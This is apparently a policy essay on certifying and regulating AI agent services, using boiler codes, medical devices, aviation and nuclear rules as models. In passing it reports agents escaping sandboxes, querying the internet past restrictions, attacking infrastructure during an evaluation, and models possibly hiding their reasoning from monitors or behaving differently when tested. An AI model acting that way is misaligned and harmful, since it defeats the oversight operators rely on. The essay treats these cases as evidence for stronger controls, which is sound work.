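Even a code like this would leave some risk. OpenAI tightened its isolation over the summer, but in September another agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

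### Three ways to approve changes

Regulators of other products have found three ways to deal with changes after approval. They can review each substantial change, agree in advance which changes are allowed, or certify the company's procedure for making changes.

| Approach | Example | What triggers a new review | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-approval | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | Reviews are slow, and the company usually judges whether a change counts |
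| Pre-agreed plan | US medical devices | A change outside the plan | The plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw |
| Certified process | Aviation software | A change that could appreciably affect airworthiness | A small change can grow after its first review, as at Boeing |
| Certified process | Vehicle updates under UN Regulation 156 | An update that affects an approved feature | The manufacturer makes the first judgement |
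| Certified process | ISO/IEC 42001 | Yearly audits and renewal every three years | It sets no minimum level of safety |

**Re-approval** is the easiest option to understand but the hardest to carry out when software changes often. If an operator made one substantial change a week and each review took six weeks, six changes would always be waiting for approval. Companies would also be tempted to describe large changes as small ones or to delay security fixes.

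The EU AI Act relies partly on pre-agreed plans, exempting changes from a new review if the provider planned and documented them in the original assessment. For most high-risk systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so re-approval may involve no outside party.

**Pre-agreed plans** are most developed in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of devices that use AI submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their original application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that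 some modifications still need a new submission, and that changes must stay within the device's intended use. The plan is optional, and FDA reviewers decide which changes are suitable for it.

A plan for an agent service could let the operator add tools from an approved list or run more agents, up to a limit, if the changed service passes specified tests. The plan should compare each new version with the one the regulator originally approved. If it instead compared each monitor with its predecessor and allowed the detection rate for forbidden actions to fall by up to one percentage point each time, the rate could fall from 95 to 85 per cent over ten permitted updates.

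Medical devices are also easier to test. A program that looks for fractures in X-rays has a narrow purpose, and doctors can label a set of images to check it against. An agent service may have thousands of purposes, and customers invent new ones every day.

**Process certification** handles frequent changes best, because the certificate covers how the company works. Developers of aviation software have to analyse what each change might affect and repeat the relevant tests. UN Regulation 156, which the European Union applies to new cars, requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates. The system has to record which software each vehicle runs and identify updates that affect approved features such as braking. Both arrangements also require approval of the product itself.

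ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is not paired with any such product approval. A certified organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, assign responsibility for them and correct problems, and an auditor checks that it does so. As with ISO/IEC 27001, two certified companies may have very different protections. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certification, but that did not prevent the incidents it disclosed in 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names the standard as one influence on OpenAI's approach to risk, which is a weaker commitment than certification.

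A mix of approaches would probably work best for an AI regulator. Routine software updates could go through a certified process and foreseeable changes through a plan, while new outbound connections or much more capable models could require re-approval.

### European standards and NIST's overlays

The European Union has begun to add technical detail to its AI Act through harmonised standards. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the part of the law that the standard covers. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has published the first, EN 18286:2026, on quality management for high-risk systems. The Commission announced it on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

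EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have procedures for managing modifications, among other things. It is therefore another form of process certification, although in most cases providers can apply it without an outside certifier. The Act's requirements for logging, human oversight and cybersecurity need separate standards, which the Commission had not yet published when EN 18286 appeared.

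The delay matters less now that the EU has postponed the duties themselves. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and border control, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The Commission's draft guidelines would treat linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a provider could not avoid the rules by splitting the work. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that a manufacturer also could not leave the high-risk category by following harmonised standards and assessing its own product.

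The Commission relies on private standards organisations to write these texts, which raises the same questions about influence as the boiler code did. On 27 November the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness about their work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

A general agent service for programmers might not count as high-risk, since the category depends mainly on the system's intended purpose. The Act has separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

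In the United States, NIST is writing voluntary control overlays that adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue for AI systems. Its August 2025 proposal listed five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents working together. NIST planned to issue the drafts one use at a time, beginning in late 2025. SP 800-53 already calls for organisations to analyse how a change will affect security before they make it. An overlay could usefully specify that replacing the model always requires this analysis.

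The developers may produce their own standard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

### A more capable model on unchanged servers

Suppose a company has a certified service whose agents write and run code for customers. The company then installs a more capable model but keeps the same servers, firmware, cables and list of permitted addresses, and customers might notice only that the answers are better.

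| Clause | What stays valid | What needs another test |
|---|---|---|
| Building and hardware | Walls, cables, chip identities, firmware | Only that nothing has changed |
| Access to weights | Door controls and staff vetting | The limit on outbound data, and whether the site is secure enough for a more valuable model |
| Isolation | Separation by missing cables or separate machines | Every barrier made of software |
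| Outbound access | The list of permitted addresses | Shared services, and what the new model can do through permitted sites |
| Logging | Storage that nobody can rewrite | Whether the entries match what the agents did |
| Monitoring | The alarm line to staff on duty | How many forbidden actions staff notice, and how soon |
| Shutdown | Independent power and network switches | How much harm agents could do before somebody uses them |

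Some of these tests are simple. If the new model's smallest usable copy is half the size of the old one's, the 8S/T limit on outbound data also halves, and a device still set to the old limit would violate the code.

Isolation is much harder to certify. Installing a more capable model is like raising a boiler's permitted pressure, except that no formula gives the sandbox strength needed for a model's level of capability.

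Suppose testers gave the old model 1,000 chances to escape and it failed every time. They could be 95 per cent confident that its success rate was below about 0.3 per cent per attempt. OpenAI's July tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and a rate of 0.3 per cent would still produce about 60 escapes in a run of 20,000. A single escaped agent could also show the others how to get out. The old result sets no limit on the new model's success rate, because it doesn't show whether the sandbox was strong or the old model was unable to find its flaws.

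The tests may also be too short or too easy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had missed, so OpenAI withdrew access and wrote new evaluations.

The new test should therefore use the new model, preferably without its usual restraints. If a model is told not to attack the barrier and leaves it alone, the inspector learns little about the barrier. In the July evaluation, OpenAI found that its public product's instructions and surrounding software could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely, but somebody can change those instructions in minutes.

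A test like this can be dangerous, since the July attack began during an evaluation. The operator would need to run it behind a second barrier, with dummy targets and no live internet connection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar practice, in which teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its research systems. A failure to escape is only moderately good evidence, because a model may recognise the test and behave differently.

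Monitoring might get worse even if the monitor doesn't change. OpenAI's system partly relies on reading a model's written reasoning. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays a claim by Axios's unnamed sources that some unreleased models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning. The claim is hard to check, but an inspector could test for the problem by staging forbidden actions with the new model and comparing the monitor's detection rate with its rate for the old model.

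The regulator also needs a rule for when a model is different enough to require all this. Version numbers are a poor guide because even a minor update can behave differently. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of honesty and of staying within its authorised task. A better rule would require a short set of tests for any new weights and the full set when a model crosses a capability threshold.

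OpenAI already does something similar. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes monitoring rules for models at least as capable as one called Sol, with wider rules for Astra. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI said that when it concluded in August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it kept many jobs paused until they met a stricter standard. A regulator could require the same of every operator, with someone other than the operator deciding when the standard had been met.

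### Safety cases

Fixed rules are hard to write for systems that nobody has built yet. One alternative is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, following the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people.

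The operator begins with a claim, divides it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the agent service, the main claim might be that no agent can reach an unapproved system for more than ten minutes. The operator could support this by arguing that all traffic passes through one filter, that agents can't alter the filter, and that staff will stop any agent that gets past it. The evidence would include a cable inspection, test attacks by the current model and timed drills.

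After a new model is introduced, the cable inspection still counts, but the attacks and drills are out of date. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguish an argument that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe from an argument that the controls would hold even if it tried. An increase in capability alone can invalidate the argument from inability.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents for any frontier reinforcement learning run to continue. In reinforcement learning, models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. The documents would cover the model's training, containment and monitoring. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* lists the internal checks. Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. Senior reviewers, including the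 head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the documents' argument, and the run pauses automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's proposal covers only reinforcement learning and leaves out deployment, which is a large gap for certifying deployment systems. OpenAI also admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. Everyone with a veto works for the company, which loses money when training stops. thezvi is unsure that the plan would be enough but thinks that carrying it out fully would greatly improve on current practice.

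An older criticism of safety cases in general is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. OpenAI's dissenting report is a sensible response to this problem, but it would be more convincing if its author didn't work for OpenAI.

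Safety cases also require more expertise from the regulator. An inspector can check a pressure limit with a gauge, but judging a long argument about a new model takes people skilled enough to have written it. A regulator would do better to keep fixed rules for cables, logs and switches, and to ask for a safety case only on questions whose answers depend on the model.

OpenAI's proposal also includes a plan for pausing all affected runs when a new problem, such as an unknown security flaw, could invalidate the argument. A licence could require the operator to list in advance the discoveries that would invalidate it. Obvious examples would be an agent escaping its sandbox and a monitor missing more staged actions than the safety case allowed.

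## Reporting failures, recalling hardware and revising the code

A list of discoveries that would invalidate a licence is useful only if the operator reports those discoveries. Boiler regulators learn about failures from accident investigations and inspectors' records, and have several ways to turn these findings into rules.

### From an explosion to a clause

After a vessel bursts, investigators need to find out whether it met the code. If it didn't, the regulator has an enforcement problem and the text can stay as it is. If people read a clause differently, the committee can publish an interpretation explaining the existing wording. If the vessel met the code and still burst, that is the best evidence that the code needs changing.

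The Grover boiler was legal because Massachusetts had no rule against its lap seam. ASME's first code, ten years later, required butt joints on drums more than 36 inches across. In a butt joint, the plates meet edge to edge under riveted straps, so there is no overlap to hide a crack. The code still allowed lap seams on smaller drums at pressures up to 100 pounds per square inch.

That clause did not apply to lap-seam boilers already in use, so the code had separate rules for existing installations. It set an age limit of twenty years for common horizontal lap-seam boilers running above 50 pounds per square inch, but gave owners five years before they had to scrap any for age alone. The Grover boiler was about fourteen years old when it exploded, so the limit would not have forced its retirement.

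Boiler explosions are now rare, so inspectors' records of violations matter more. In Alaska, insurers' inspectors must file their reports within 15 days, according to the National Board's digest. In Alabama, a state inspector must verify that the owner has corrected a violation before unlocking the boiler. The National Board has published counts of violations by type of part, which can reveal a failing device before it causes many accidents. Alabama enforces a separate ASME standard for boiler controls, which requires two low-water cutoffs on a steam boiler in case one fails.

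ASME issues some changes first as code cases. In the late 1990s, it used them to let designers divide tensile strength by 3.5 instead of 4, and it put the new figure into the main code in 1999. States and provinces don't have to accept code cases or interpretations. Alaska considers them one at a time, and Alberta doesn't accept them automatically, although it adopts new editions immediately.

Exemptions for old equipment can last too long. In July 2001 an antique steam tractor exploded at a fairground in Medina, Ohio, and killed five people. Ohio had not required inspections of such engines. After the explosion, it set up a licensing scheme for them. Alaska exempts some antique boilers from its construction rules, but their owners need a special permit to exhibit them.

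### What AI companies have to report

California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definition of a "critical safety incident". The text of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from a database of AI laws, has four triggers:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
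- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The last trigger does not apply during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

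| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after it has good reason to believe an incident occurred | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer, to the state emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours, as in New York | January 2027 |
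| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developer of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer, through an EU platform | Warning in 24 hours, full notification in 72 | September 2026 |

In all three states, a developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as in Illinois. The New York governor signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 6 July as the signing date in Illinois.

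Under the enacted text, California's reporting deadline is 15 days from the discovery of an incident, so a developer that took a year to notice a theft could still report it on time. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised the deadline differently, as 15 days from the incident itself.

The European duties are broader. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the AI Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The detailed deadlines come from a code of practice that CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes as voluntary. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code counts the theft of model weights as such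 a breach, even if nobody is hurt. Developers then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must also analyse the root cause, which a committee would need before changing a clause. (High-risk systems have a separate reporting duty, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that the Commission's draft guidance on it leaves out general-purpose models.)

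Chip makers come under the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to hardware as well as software, according to the Irish NCSC's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says manufacturers must report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Most of the Act's other duties start in December 2027, but this one already covers products sold before then, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product, but nobody has to search old products for flaws. This is sensible for old equipment, because a report costs far less than a redesign.

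Many failures that a technical code would cover still fall outside these rules:

- *Chips.* A laboratory finds a flaw in a chip's security hardware before anyone exploits it, or a batch of chips silently produces wrong results.
- *Sites.* An inspector finds an undeclared cable or a gap in the shielding. The state duties apply to developers, so a landlord who found the same fault would have nothing to report.
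- *Isolation.* An agent gets out of its sandbox but injures nobody and doesn't deceive its developer.

The July attack on Hugging Face might not have counted as a reportable incident in California, the only one of the three states whose law was in force. The attack caused no known injuries, and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test was "designed to elicit" what the agents did.

The reports may also do little to improve the rules. All three states exempt them from public-records laws and will publish anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. With so few developers, a summary detailed enough to help an engineer could easily reveal the company's identity. The New York and Illinois agencies must also recommend any changes their laws need. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends a shared classification of AI incidents,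 with a response plan for each type. A shared classification would make reports from different companies easier to compare.

### Pilots' mistakes and software flaws

Aviation has a separate channel for reporting mistakes that did no harm. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew descended too early, and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

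Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports, which NASA uses to warn about problems such as confusing charts or faulty equipment. But people choose whether to report, so the number of reports can't be used to measure how often a mistake happens. Nobody has measured how many crashes the system has prevented.

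Software engineers rely on publicity instead. The CVE list, which the non-profit MITRE has run since 1999 with US government funding, gives each publicly known flaw a number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Since 2021 a US agency has also listed the flaws that attackers are using and set deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. The security company Bitsight reported in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix the listed flaws and 621 days to fix others. The listing probably helped, but attackers still had months to exploit many of the listed flaws.

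Publicizing a flaw before a fix exists is also dangerous. An unofficial guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, points out that the new EU platform will hold a register of unfixed flaws, which makes it an attractive target. European authorities may therefore delay passing a report on.

An AI regulator would need both a reporting system that waives punishment for mistakes, such as a technician connecting the wrong cable, and a public catalogue of chip flaws. Each flaw should be listed once owners have a way to protect themselves. The waiver should not cover a company that hides a break-in.

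### A flaw in 100,000 chips

Suppose researchers discover that anyone who can open a server can load forged firmware onto its AI chips and copy their secret keys. The flaw affects 100,000 chips at ten sites. The chips are a year old, cost $27,000 each and should last four years, so together they lose $675 million in value each year.

A faulty chip can't be repaired the way a bad weld can. A welder can grind out the weld, fill the gap and examine the same spot again, but a chip's circuits are built in layers far too small to rework. Firmware can sometimes bypass a faulty circuit, but only if the designers left a way to do so, and no repair can make a key secret again after someone has copied it. A design flaw also affects every chip made to that design, whereas a bad weld affects only one vessel. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of an Nvidia chip used in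 Nintendo's Switch console. Nintendo could sell corrected consoles, but it couldn't fix the millions already in people's homes.

The regulator has four options. The figures below are assumptions for illustration:

- *Patch.* The manufacturer takes two months to write and test new firmware, and owners take another month to install it. Each chip is out of use for a day and then runs 5 per cent slower.
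- *Restrict use.* Owners move protected model weights to other chips within a week. The work left for the affected chips is worth 30 per cent less.
- *Site controls.* Owners fit an alarmed case to each eight-chip server for $2,000, at a rate of 12 servers a day per site. Extra guards cost $1 million a year per site.
- *Replace.* The manufacturer needs six months to produce a corrected chip and can then supply 5,000 a month. Installation and inspection cost $500 a chip.

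| Option | Time to finish | Cost over three years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 3 months | $95 million | May be impossible, and chips need new keys |
| Restrict use | 1 week | $610 million | Protected work needs other chips |
| Site controls | 3.5 months | $55 million | Depend on the owner's honesty |
| Replace | 26 months | $2.75 billion | Most chips stay exposed for over a year |

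The cost of replacement overstates the owners' loss, because they would have bought new chips eventually. If they throw the old ones away, they lose the rest of those chips' working lives, worth about $1.1 billion. Intel took a charge of $475 million in 1994, mainly to replace Pentium processors that made rare errors in division, so a recall on this scale would be large even for a chip maker.

The supply of new chips matters as much as their price. If 2,500 new chips arrived each month, replacement would take 46 months, but the old chips would be due for retirement after 36.

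If a patch works, it is the best choice. If it doesn't, the decision depends on who might exploit the flaw. Site controls protect well against an outside thief but poorly against an owner who wants to falsify a chip's reports to a regulator. Baker and colleagues suggest that insecure chips may need replacing, or that monitoring devices outside the chips could take over some of the checks. But many of those devices don't exist yet, and the $2,000 case in this example might not stop an expert.

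A combination would probably make sense. Owners could restrict all the chips at once, lift the restriction on 90,000 of them when the cases are ready, and replace the 10,000 that handle the most valuable weights. That would cost about $400 million and take eight months. The regulator would also need a register of chips to know which sites to contact.

The NRC can usually impose a new requirement on an existing reactor only if it substantially improves safety at a reasonable cost, but cost doesn't matter if the plant would otherwise lack adequate protection. An AI regulator could treat old equipment the same way. It could let a data centre keep its old walls when a slightly better design appears, but require a fix if anyone with simple tools can copy a chip's key, because the chip no longer has the property its certificate describes.

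### Learning from failures that must not happen often

On one view, the boiler code's method of learning from accidents is useless for AI. Engineers in the 1880s could study more than a hundred boiler explosions a year, but a regulator can't wait for a hundred thefts of dangerous models, and the first serious failure could affect every copy of a system at once.

Engineers can write some safety rules before a failure occurs. ASME published its first rules for nuclear vessels in 1963, without waiting for a commercial reactor vessel to burst. Its engineers could rely on theory and tests of samples, and a regulator could do the same for cables, power switches and the parts of a chip that protect its key. Regulators need other evidence to write rules for a model's behaviour.

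**Near misses** are more common than disasters. If one sandbox escape in a hundred caused serious harm, a regulator that studied every escape would have a hundred times as many cases as one that studied only the harmful ones. Reports of near misses help only if someone acts on them. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread what was happening. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer wrote memos about the danger, but clear instructions had not reached other plants by March 1979, when nearly the same sequence of events damaged the reactor at Three Mile Island. Similarly, one team at OpenAI saw an agent on the internet in May, but this did not lead the company to prevent the July attack.

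A low count of small incidents can also be misleading. On the day the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, visiting managers were celebrating its seven years without a lost-time injury. That record included injuries from accidents such as slips and falls, which had little to do with the pressure in the well.

**Deliberate testing** can reveal weaknesses before a natural disaster or an attack does. In the 1990s the NRC sent mock attackers to American nuclear plants and found significant weaknesses at nearly half of them, although no terrorists had attacked those plants. The plants knew the dates well in advance, so they might have done worse against a real attack. These tests can give a committee specific weaknesses to address in its rules, but they can't show how likely a real attack is, and mock attackers may miss a method that real ones would use.

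**Sharing between firms** has the most impressive results, although it is hard to tell how much sharing contributed to them. US airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed a joint safety team in the late 1990s to study accident data and agree on improvements. The team claims to have helped cut the risk of death on commercial flights by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, but newer aircraft would have brought some of that reduction anyway. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up their own institute to inspect plants and circulate reports of faults. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one by the mid-1990s.

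AI companies compete more directly than nuclear plants do, and a warning about a broken sandbox may reveal how a company trains its models. But AI companies buy chips from the same few suppliers, so a hardware flaw that one company finds is probably in its competitors' data centres too. Requiring companies to warn other operators within days, through the regulator and without being named, would protect those operators much sooner than a yearly summary would.
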